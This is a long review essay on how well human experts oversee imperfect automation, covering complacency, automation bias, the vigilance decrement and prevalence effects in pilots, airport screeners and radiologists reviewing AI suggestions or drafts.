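People's performance also depends on how the automation fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people several trials with a perfect aid in a similar simulation. Then the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. When the aid disappeared, people took longer to find the fault and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy far more.

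The radiologist usually faces the worse of these two situations. If the AI produced no report, she would read the image herself. But a draft that misses an abnormality and describes the lungs as clear gives her wrong advice. To notice the error, she has to do the work that the draft appears to have done already.

Her AI might also decline gradually instead of failing once. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalysed a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which an aid's reliability fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, unannounced. The 60 participants were less likely to report small losses if the aid had started at 90% reliability rather than 75%. They may have noticed less, or they may have wanted more evidence before complaining about a good aid. Either way, an overseer's employer is less likely to hear about a small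 decline.

### Is the first failure the hardest to catch?

Some researchers believe that people are especially poor at detecting the first failure after a period of reliable performance, and that they improve once they know the machine can fail. If this "first-failure effect" is strong, most of the danger comes from that first failure, and an overseer who has missed one failure is fairly reliable afterwards.

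The evidence is mixed on whether people detect failures better after experiencing one. Among the Berlin students, an earlier failure cut errors by about three-quarters, and Merlo and colleagues found in 2000 that detection improved after the first failure. But Parasuraman and colleagues tested people for an hour and forty minutes with a computer that failed at least twice every ten minutes. Those whose computer had constant reliability still missed two-thirds of the failures, so they clearly had trouble with more than the first one. Wickens and colleagues examined only first failures, so their study can't settle the question.

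One possible reason for the disagreement is that people in these experiments did not all find out about the failures. When a Berlin student accepted a wrong diagnosis, the repair did not work and the warning light stayed red, so she knew she had made a mistake. In the engine experiment, a fault that nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds, so a person could miss many failures and still believe the automation had never failed.

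Missed nodules are more like the vanishing faults, so the first failure the radiologist discovers could be the tenth. If so, the improvement after a first failure will not come until someone tells her about a missed nodule, perhaps months later when the patient returns.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Pilots are used to dividing their attention between instruments, and they know what a failing engine looks like. In 1998 Singh and colleagues gave pilots and non-pilots a simulation like the one Parasuraman's group had used. The pilots detected more of the automation's failures, but both groups showed complacency. Galster and Parasuraman found the effect again in 2001 among private pilots qualified to fly by instruments, who noticed fewer engine faults when an alerting system monitored the engines for them than when they monitored the engines themselves.

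Singh and colleagues found in 2001 that an hour of practice with the machine did not prevent complacency. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training, and reported more complacency when automation was highly and constantly reliable. Both experiments gave beginners brief experience with a tool, far less than a pilot gains over a career, so they provide little evidence about domain expertise.

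Air traffic controllers do work closer to the radiologist's, because they search a complicated image for something that may not be there. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulated future system where pilots choose their own routes. A computer warned the controllers when two aircraft were going to come too close. While it worked properly, the controllers performed better and had less mental workload.

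The controllers were less likely to detect a particular conflict when the computer was imperfect than when they worked without it. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, recordings of the controllers' eyes showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display fewer times. They had the skill to see the conflict, since controllers detected it more often without the computer, but some of them did not look for it enough.

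In a 1998 experiment on automation bias, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator whose automation sometimes failed without any alert, for example by not carrying out an altitude change correctly. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The simulator also gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who responded to the warning shut the engine down, and many of them later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared.

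Students did no worse than the pilots in a simpler version of this work. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without one missed 3%. The pilots' knowledge did not eliminate the problem, though the tasks differed too much to conclude that students are better overseers than airline pilots. Mosier and colleagues reported in 2001 that crews of two made about as many of these errors as pilots flying alone.

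In other cases, pilots have followed an automated aid despite direct evidence that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. The two conditions call for different responses, and a pilot can feel the difference in how the aircraft moves. Pilots made more correct decisions when an aid correctly identified where the ice was. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots without one, and the harm was greater if the aid also gave instructions on how to respond.

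The evidence about professionals is mixed. Experiments with students suggest that the more a machine does, the better people perform in normal conditions and the worse they perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about tall trees falling harder. In 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning reported little support for it among professional operators in realistic simulators. Critics, including Christopher Wickens, answered that the samples were too small to rule out the effect, and that the operators had complained of losing touch with the process when it was highly automated.

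A small study that finds no effect doesn't prove that there is none, but students in a laboratory may not behave like people who run a plant for a living. The operators' complaints could even be a sign of expertise, if the operators knew they were losing track of the plant and compensated for it. However, Jamieson and Skraaning compared higher and lower levels of automation, and did not test whether operators became less alert as a run without errors got longer.

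### Looking without seeing

The most widely accepted explanation of these results, which Parasuraman and Manzey argued for in their 2010 review, is that people who have several tasks move their attention away from the one that a machine is doing well. This accounts for the near-perfect detection when monitoring was the only task, and for the controllers who looked at the radar less. Expertise does not prevent this, since even a skilled controller can't recognise a conflict while she is looking at something else.

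Where people look doesn't fully explain the missed failures, so designers can't solve the problem just by putting the automated task where people are already looking. In 1997 Duley and colleagues found that people still missed the automation's failures when the engine gauges were laid over the window in which they tracked the moving target, which put the gauges in front of anyone doing the tracking.

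The Berlin experiments suggest why. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, 18 students followed its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped some of the essential readings, but the other 11 had opened all of them. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid. Those who missed it did not, so they may not have registered the contradiction.

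The researchers therefore questioned the 88 students in the other experiment as soon as they had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which is what the aid's diagnosis implied, but the flow had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

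Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in front of them because their minds are on something else. The number of students is very small, and memory is an imperfect guide to attention. A student might have taken in the low reading, explained it away, and then remembered the value that fitted her decision. But students in the other experiment spent little time on contradictory readings, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

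Measuring checking by what an overseer opens would therefore miss this failure. A hospital would count the radiologist's check as complete because its log recorded that she had opened the image. In the earlier formula, a clean run might lower both q, the share of drafts she reads, and d, the share of errors she recognises in those drafts, but the hospital could see only the fall in q from its log.

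Experts may have an advantage when automation fails. In a 2008 study by Schriver and colleagues, cited by Manzey's group, expert pilots paid more attention than less expert ones to the relevant signs when a failure was present, and more attention was associated with better decisions. Experts may notice a sign of trouble because they know what it means, even if they are only half looking for it. But in a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), professional pilots looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode and then acted as if it had shown a different one.

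### What the experiments leave unknown about experts

These studies justify the conclusion that experts are not immune. They are much less informative about whether expertise slows the fall in the catch rate, because no experiment combined the two comparisons that the question requires:

| Experiment | Participants | Compared experts with novices? | Varied the length of the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
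| Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996 | Non-pilots | No | Yes, one early or late failure |
| Manzey and colleagues | Engineering students | No | Yes, 5 or 20 correct diagnoses |
| Singh and colleagues, 1998 | Pilots and non-pilots | Yes | No |
| Galster and Parasuraman, 2001 | Pilots | No | No |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Controllers | No | No |

The 1998 experiment comes closest to answering this question. It supports the view that experts catch a higher share of failures, and it shows that constant reliability lowers that share in pilots too. But the pilots kept encountering failures rather than a long run without errors, and the failures they noticed may have kept them more alert than four hundred good drafts would.

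The missing experiment would have to be large. Suppose that a long clean run reduces novices' catch rate from 60% to 30% and experts' from 90% to 80%. Even with a benefit of expertise that big, researchers would need about 140 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if each person meets only one failure. Half of the 550 or so participants would have to be experts, and the difficulty of recruiting that many is probably why nobody has done this with air traffic controllers.

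The simulations may also understate how much expertise can help. In most of them, the automation failed at unpredictable times and for no visible reason, so experts could not learn where it was likely to fail and check there first.

It is also uncertain how far experiments with several tasks apply to people whose only job is to review. Participants who watched only the gauges caught nearly every failure, which seems reassuring about such reviewers. But they were looking for an obvious movement of a pointer, and they had at least two failures to find every ten minutes. A radiologist may see no error for weeks, and a faint nodule is much harder to spot.

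She also has other demands on her attention while she checks drafts. Colleagues telephone with questions, urgent scans arrive, and time spent on one draft delays the sixty behind it. If the attention account is right, she will behave more like the people who were flying and pumping fuel than like those who only watched the gauges. A hospital could reduce these demands by giving her protected time for checking, and this evidence suggests that might improve her catch rate more than another hour of practice with the software. She would still be searching for very rare errors, which tires people even when they have nothing else to do.

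## Does attention fade in people who inspect for a living?

Research on watching for rare signals began in the Second World War, when radar operators started to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch the hand of a clock for two hours. The hand normally moved one position at a time but occasionally jumped two. After half an hour the observers noticed fewer double jumps, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

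This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement, and it still influences working rules. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, note that European law lets airport security officers, known as screeners, inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They believe the limit came from vigilance experiments, not from studies of baggage. Airports are a good place to test whether professionals escape the decrement, because many airports add images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags and record how many the screeners catch.

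### Three explanations for the decline

According to resource theory, as Helton and Russell (2015) describe it, attention declines because the mental resources that people use to control it run low. Someone who has to judge more images per minute should run short of them sooner. According to underload theory, attention declines because the task is monotonous, so people's minds should wander most when they have little to do.

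In 2020 Rubinstein proposed dynamic-allocation resource theory, which says that inspectors still have resources but try to save them. They search each image for less time and report fewer targets, perhaps without realising that they have changed their approach. The three theories predict different results:

| Theory | When detection should fall most | Speed of decisions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
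| Resource theory | When images come quickly | Slower | More |
| Underload theory | When there is little to inspect | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Dynamic allocation | When images come quickly | Faster | Fewer |

Researchers have not settled the matter. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes resource theory as the most popular explanation of why attention fades over time, but calls it vague.

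Mackworth's clock is also a poor model of many inspection jobs. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out that a signal in a traditional vigilance task may last less than a second, so an observer who looks away misses it. A bag stays on the screen until the officer moves the belt. The radiologist's X-ray also stays in view, so she can lose concentration for a moment without missing the nodule, as long as she doesn't end her search too soon.

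### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, compared with 25% when threats were more frequent. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues have found this prevalence effect even when people can study each image for as long as they like.

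Radiologists are affected too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Fourteen specialists with 5 to 30 years of experience shared the work, and each added case went to one of them. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the mammograms showed cancer.

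The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers also knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. Changing only the number of cancers would have been impractical, because specialists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

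The specialists seem to have been both less willing to report cancer in the clinic and less able to find it. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases there and on 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the formulas for signal detection, their criterion was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and their sensitivity was 1.37 and 1.79. A change of criterion alone would have raised the miss rate from the laboratory's 12% to about 17%, not to the clinic's 30%. This calculation is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases, but it suggests that the specialists also searched less thoroughly in the clinic. In Wolfe's own model of rare targets, people need more evidence before they report a target and also give up the search sooner.

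*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. A radiologist checking AI drafts would have about as few errors to find if the AI got one draft in 400 wrong, and fewer if the AI were better.

Evans and colleagues also cite evidence of a prevalence effect in experts who screen for cervical cancer, and Wolfe's group has found one in airport security officers. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether expertise makes the effect smaller. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, they asked medical professionals and novices to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up half of the images at first and then a fifth. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became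 more reluctant to report blast cells as the cells became rarer, but the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of how experts and novices respond as targets become rarer, and the experts did better. But the frequency of targets fell only from one in two to one in five, a far smaller drop than an overseer of a good AI experiences.

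Other medical experiments conflict with it. In *Hip fracture or not*, specialists became more cautious about reporting a fracture when fractures were rare, while doctors from other fields, such as dentists and neurologists, reported them more readily. Expertise seems to have caused the specialists' caution, perhaps because they had learned what to expect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, though the task may have been too easy to show one.

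### What happens to screeners during a shift

*Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed a test in which 66 working screeners inspected simulated bags without breaks for four hours or until they had seen 1,000 images. The screeners caught fewer threats as the hours passed, but also raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not change significantly.

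Ghylin and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate the time screeners spent searching from the time they spent on everything else, including deciding whether an object was a threat. After the first hour, screeners spent less time searching. When they correctly identified a threat, the rest of the decision took as long as before. They seem to have remained able to recognise weapons but given themselves less time to find them. For security reasons, the researchers multiplied the published rates by an undisclosed number, so the results don't show how many more weapons a tired screener would miss.

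A shorter experiment found no loss of ability. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a 2020 study in which 71 professional screeners each completed two hour-long tests. An eighth of the bags contained a threat in one test, and half did in the other. One group rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of screening, while the other worked straight through. The breaks made no difference to performance, although screeners who went without them reported more distress.

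The screeners did become more or less suspicious depending on how often they saw threats. After the first 20 minutes, they raised fewer false alarms if threats were rare and more if threats were common. The researchers had told them beforehand how common threats would be, but the full effect appeared only once the screeners had experienced this themselves. If the same is true of overseers, their suspicion will depend less on a warning that the AI makes mistakes than on the error-free run that follows.

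Results from real checkpoints depend on how fast the bags arrive. In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez analysed screeners' responses to fictional weapons at one airport during sessions of up to 30 minutes. The catch rate was stable when screeners inspected relatively few bags. Above 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of weapons missed therefore more than doubled over the half hour, from 6% to 13%.

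Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at another airport. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group's catch rate fell during a session only when the load was high, as it was for about 15% of images. These screeners also decided faster and sent slightly fewer bags to be searched by hand as sessions went on. Overall, the two groups caught almost the same share of the fictional weapons, 85.5% and 85.7%.

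The screeners did worse when they were busy, which is the opposite of what underload theory predicts. Resource theory explains the effect of load but not why the screeners became faster. Dynamic allocation fits best. However, the screeners could end a session when they felt tired, and most did not work for the full hour, so the study may understate the effect of a compulsory hour.

A much larger dataset shows that the decline can begin within the usual 20-minute session. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of results from one European airport, covering 1,482 screeners and 642,035 test images after unsuitable data were excluded. The catch rate fell as a session went on, and it fell faster when screeners had more bags to inspect.

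The fall was small. In their model, a screener one standard deviation further into her session caught about 0.3 percentage points fewer weapons, from a catch rate of about 87%. Screeners differed from each other far more, with one a standard deviation below average expected to catch about 80% and one a standard deviation above about 92%. For an airport, choosing and training good screeners therefore matters more than how long they have been working, at least within sessions of normal length.

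The researchers also found that, as the session went on, screeners spent less time on images in which they missed a weapon, but hardly less on those in which they found one. This again suggests that they ended unsuccessful searches sooner. Neither Latscha's group nor Buser's could measure false alarms properly, so they could not tell whether screeners had become less able to detect threats or had changed how much evidence they needed before reporting one.

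### Two hundred mammograms in a row

Results from breast screening are similar. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed 360 specialists in England who read mammograms from more than a million women. The data came from a trial in which two specialists often read the same batch in opposite orders, so the researchers could check that the women at the end of a batch were not simply healthier.

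The specialists recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, and 3.24% by the 200th case without a break of at least 20 minutes. Their average reading time also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. The number of cancers they detected did not fall significantly, so the researchers concluded that the specialists became more accurate as they worked.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for false alarms than for missed cancers. The researchers' estimate amounts to about 8% fewer cancers detected over 200 cases, with a margin of error from 21% fewer to 3% more. They contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which found a fall of about 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for 100 cases is a fall of about 4%, so the two studies may differ more in the certainty of their estimates than in the size of the fall.

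Professional inspectors' performance clearly still declines over time, but the decline is often small and grows with the load. Much of it seems to come from faster and less suspicious decisions rather than a loss of skill. Expertise isn't necessarily what keeps the decline small. None of these workplace studies included novices doing the same job, and self-paced searching may be easier for anyone to sustain than watching a clock. In 2019 Chavaillaz and colleagues gave novices an hour of simulated baggage screening with different break schedules and found no difference in performance between the schedules.

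### When a detection aid points to the wrong place

Most of these professionals searched without a machine's help, whereas someone checking AI sees the machine's answer. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners with a simulated aid that drew a red frame around possible explosives, and analysed the results of 99. The screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the aid did not look for.

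The aid marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. One group of screeners got wrong alarms only on harmless bags, another got them only on bags with a gun or knife somewhere outside the frame, and a third got both kinds. Screeners missed more knives when the aid sometimes pointed to the wrong place, by about eight percentage points. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise.

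The screeners usually realised when an alarm was wrong, but Huegli and colleagues suggest that the frame led some of them to stop searching once they had dealt with it. A radiologist could do the same with an AI draft that reports a suspicious shadow at the base of the left lung. She might rightly decide that the shadow is a blood vessel, correct the draft and stop looking, missing a nodule behind the collarbone.

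The professionals caught between 90% and 93% of the bombs in all three groups. Even if they caught every bomb that the aid marked, they must also have caught at least 60% of those it failed to mark, so they were not relying only on its red frames. They rated their trust in the aid low, at about 3 out of 7, and the ratings did not differ between the groups, so greater trust does not explain the missed knives.

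In a 2005 experiment by Goh and colleagues, students searched for knives with a similar aid and missed most of them when the aid pointed to the wrong place. The professionals did much better, perhaps because of their training, but they also had colour images, which make weapons easier to see. We can learn little from either experiment about long runs without errors. The professionals' aid was wrong in 32 of its 80 alarms, and as Huegli and colleagues point out, people are unlikely to become complacent about an aid that is wrong so often.

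### Tiredness within a shift and trust over months

A night's rest between shifts relieves a radiologist's tiredness but doesn't change their trust in an AI, because they learn nothing new about the AI while they're away.

The English mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and about 3.5% by the 200th case. After breaks of 20 minutes or more, the rate rose to about 4.7% before falling again. Shorter breaks restored the rate less than a night away from work did. The breaks made the readers more cautious, but there is no evidence that they helped the readers find more cancers.

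Breaks are even less likely to remove the prevalence effect, since errors are just as rare after a break. Lyu and colleagues found that novices who had become reluctant to report blast cells during a test with feedback stayed reluctant in the next test, which had no feedback, even though half of the images at its start showed blast cells. An overseer who has learned that errors are rare could likewise keep expecting few of them after an update makes the AI worse, unless somebody tells her about the errors she misses.

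The four-month airport study found no sign that inspectors also lose alertness gradually over months. The catch rate rose slightly among screeners who worked the longer sessions and did not change significantly among the others. But those screeners had little opportunity to build up the kind of trust that worries the radiologist's hospital, because they judged the bags themselves instead of approving a machine's verdict. They also met about five fictional weapons in each of the longer sessions, and the system showed them any they had missed, so they rarely went long without a reminder that threats get through.

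A hospital could look for the two kinds of decline separately. If the radiologist is tired, she should catch fewer errors in the afternoon than in the morning, and recover by the next day. If she is coming to trust the AI too much, her catch rate on the first 20 drafts of the morning should be lower in June than in January, even after a good night's sleep and with errors that are no harder to find. More breaks might help if she is tired, but if she trusts the AI too much, she would need a reason to change her mind about it.

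## Do experienced clinicians catch an AI's mistakes?

Several research teams have deliberately given wrong AI advice to clinicians with different amounts of experience and compared how many errors they caught. These experiments are closer to the radiologist's work than baggage screening is, because the clinician sees a machine's answer and decides whether to accept it. But most of them used only a few dozen cases, so they don't measure how the number of errors experienced clinicians catch changes over months of working with a good AI.

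### Wrong suggestions for mammograms

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Beside each image the radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten were all correct, to give the system a good reputation. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category in these shares of cases:

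| Readers | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, very experienced readers chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. They were also much less likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. Even so, they chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

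The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because good advice may have raised the first figure. Nobody read the mammograms without AI suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. A very experienced reader's unaided score may well fall between the two.

Every radiologist also saw the ten correct suggestions first. Without a comparison group that saw wrong suggestions from the start, the experiment can't show whether that opening run made them more trusting. The run was short, and after it three suggestions in ten were wrong. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often. The radiologists had plenty of chances to discover that the system was unreliable, and many still followed it.

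AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar experiment from 2026, in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw the suggestion before making their own decision, the two least experienced followed the altered suggestions in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. Each pair had 60 such cases, so the difference is seven decisions and could easily be chance.

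Radiologists followed the altered suggestions about half as often when they saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, though the two most experienced still made a biased decision in about one case in six. The radiologists always saw the heat maps last, after reading the same images twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### False alarms and missed findings

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), an AI's mistakes did not sway very experienced radiologists at all. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. To build trust, the researchers first showed everyone five cases in which the AI was right. In half of the 20 scans, the AI had marked something harmless.

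Without the AI, the three trainees were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at the spots the AI had falsely marked. With the AI, they were certain in 7. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a change small enough to be due to chance. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the AI.

The trainees also benefited most from the AI. It raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, while the very experienced readers found nearly all of them without it. All three groups read faster with the AI. The very experienced readers cut their average time per scan from 154 seconds to 118 with no measurable loss of accuracy, so their faster reading looks more like efficiency than declining attention, at least over 20 scans.

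An experienced neuroradiologist can check a false alarm by examining the spot the AI marked. Half of the AI's false alarms were loops in a blood vessel, which she can recognise when she looks there. She has to search the whole image to find something the AI missed. Many of Kim's readers assumed that the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Some said that having the software encouraged complacency.

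Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when an AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (ten of the 14) without the AI and 39% (between five and six) with it.

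The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. For the cancers that the AI missed, their gaze settled 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. That small difference is unlikely to explain why they found little more than half as many of these cancers as they did without it. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

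They also recalled fewer healthy women. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, the share of correct decisions rose from 21% to 39%. Since they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, they seem to have adopted a stricter criterion. But the reading with the AI always came second, so the researchers can't rule out an effect of seeing the cases again.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news article on the published study, also reports that readers took longer when the AI had marked more areas, from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The marks drew readers' time and attention.

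These were experienced specialists, and their results are closer to the radiologist's problem than Kim's are. The radiologist's AI leaves the nodule out of its draft, just as the mammography software left out the cancers. But the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so its errors didn't follow a long run of correct results. The experiment also had no novices, so it can't show whether experience made the fall smaller.

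In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) report a survey-based experiment with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant judged three examinations of arms or hands, then saw an AI's heat map and verdict. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the set.

When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4%. As we would hope from expertise, the qualified radiographers lost less, dropping from 68.6% to 64.3%, and they improved about as much as the students when the AI was right. The students said they had changed their minds after the AI's verdict about a third of the time, and the radiographers about a fifth.

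However, the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, and more than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, where a small fracture is hard to see. Trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups between the start and the end of the study, on a scale from 0 to 5. But the ratings given after each examination averaged 3.0 for the radiographers, down from 3.9 at the start, and 3.5 for the students, down from 4.1. The radiographers' trust therefore seems to have responded faster to a bad AI.

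### Do years of experience predict who benefits?

All these experiments are small, and a much larger one found that experience predicted very little about which radiologists an AI would help. In it, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely each of 15 conditions was. The AI improved some radiologists' readings and worsened others'. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, and neither did a radiologist's accuracy without the AI.

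The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its estimate was within 20 percentage points of the truth, it slightly reduced the radiologists' average error. When it was wrong by more than 80 points, it increased their average error by about 17 points. The radiologists who did best without the AI generally still did best with it, which fits the higher start described in section one. The researchers could not test whether these radiologists' performance also declined more slowly, because they had varied the order of the conditions and could not track changes over time.

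This result doesn't necessarily contradict the smaller studies. The large experiment measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually close to the truth, while Dratsch's and Kim's groups looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. Experienced readers might lose less from bad advice but also gain less from good advice, as happened with the aneurysms, and these differences would cancel out in an overall average.

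An older study suggests that the most skilled readers may have the most to lose from computer prompts. In 2013 Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 readers who had judged 180 mammograms with and without prompts. For the 44 less skilled readers, the prompts raised the catch rate on 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, the prompts lowered the rate on 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. These six could find many of the difficult cancers unaided, so they had more correct detections to lose when the computer failed to mark a cancer.

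Luck may account for part of the result from Povyakalo's group, because they picked out the six readers after the fact. Some readers look excellent partly because they were lucky on the cases used to rank them, and they will tend to do worse the next time with or without a computer. The researchers who tested the 140 radiologists avoided this problem by ranking people on one set of X-rays and measuring the AI's effect on another. When they used the same X-rays for both, they found a strong but false link between skill and the AI's effect.

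Other evidence suggests that radiologists follow AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Sánchez describes a similar result with a language model. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, while those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

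People can give an AI too little weight on average and still make mistakes by following it. Suppose a radiologist should move 60% of the way from her own estimate towards the AI's, but moves only 30%. She loses half the value of its good advice. She also moves 30% of the way towards its bad advice, and if she was already unsure, that may be enough to change the diagnosis. She needs to be able to tell good advice from bad, and general scepticism doesn't give her that ability.

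### Five years of alerts for blood clots

Researchers have to follow clinicians in ordinary work to find out whether they check an AI less as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did this with radiologists in a large US hospital system who used an AI to help diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They analysed 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the AI at different times from August 2019 to July 2022, and slightly more than half of the scans date from after its introduction.

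When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and displayed an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. When it detected none, the scan kept its place and a grey marker appeared. The radiologist then made the diagnosis. In almost every case, she had already opened the scan when the alert arrived, so the AI's result was more like a second reading than a draft for her to approve.

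In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI reported no clot, radiologists diagnosed one anyway in 2 to 3% of cases, and that share stayed about the same throughout.

Radiologists' experience had no clear connection with how often they agreed with the AI. Those who had finished medical school at least 21 years earlier accepted 80.6% of the clots the AI reported, and those who had finished 6 to 10 years earlier accepted 87.2%. With 169 radiologists in the comparison, differences of this size could be due to chance. The researchers averaged each person's agreement over the whole period. To learn whether expertise keeps people alert, they would need to test whether rejection fell more slowly among experienced radiologists. They did not do this, although their records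 should make it possible.

The number of scans a radiologist had read made no clear difference either. Radiologists agreed with the AI between 83% and 85% of the time, whether they had read few scans or many. If each alert had made them a little more willing to accept the next one, those who had seen the most alerts should have agreed more often. The decline in rejections might therefore be partly due to changes that affected everyone, such as new colleagues, hospital policy or the vendor's improvements to the display.

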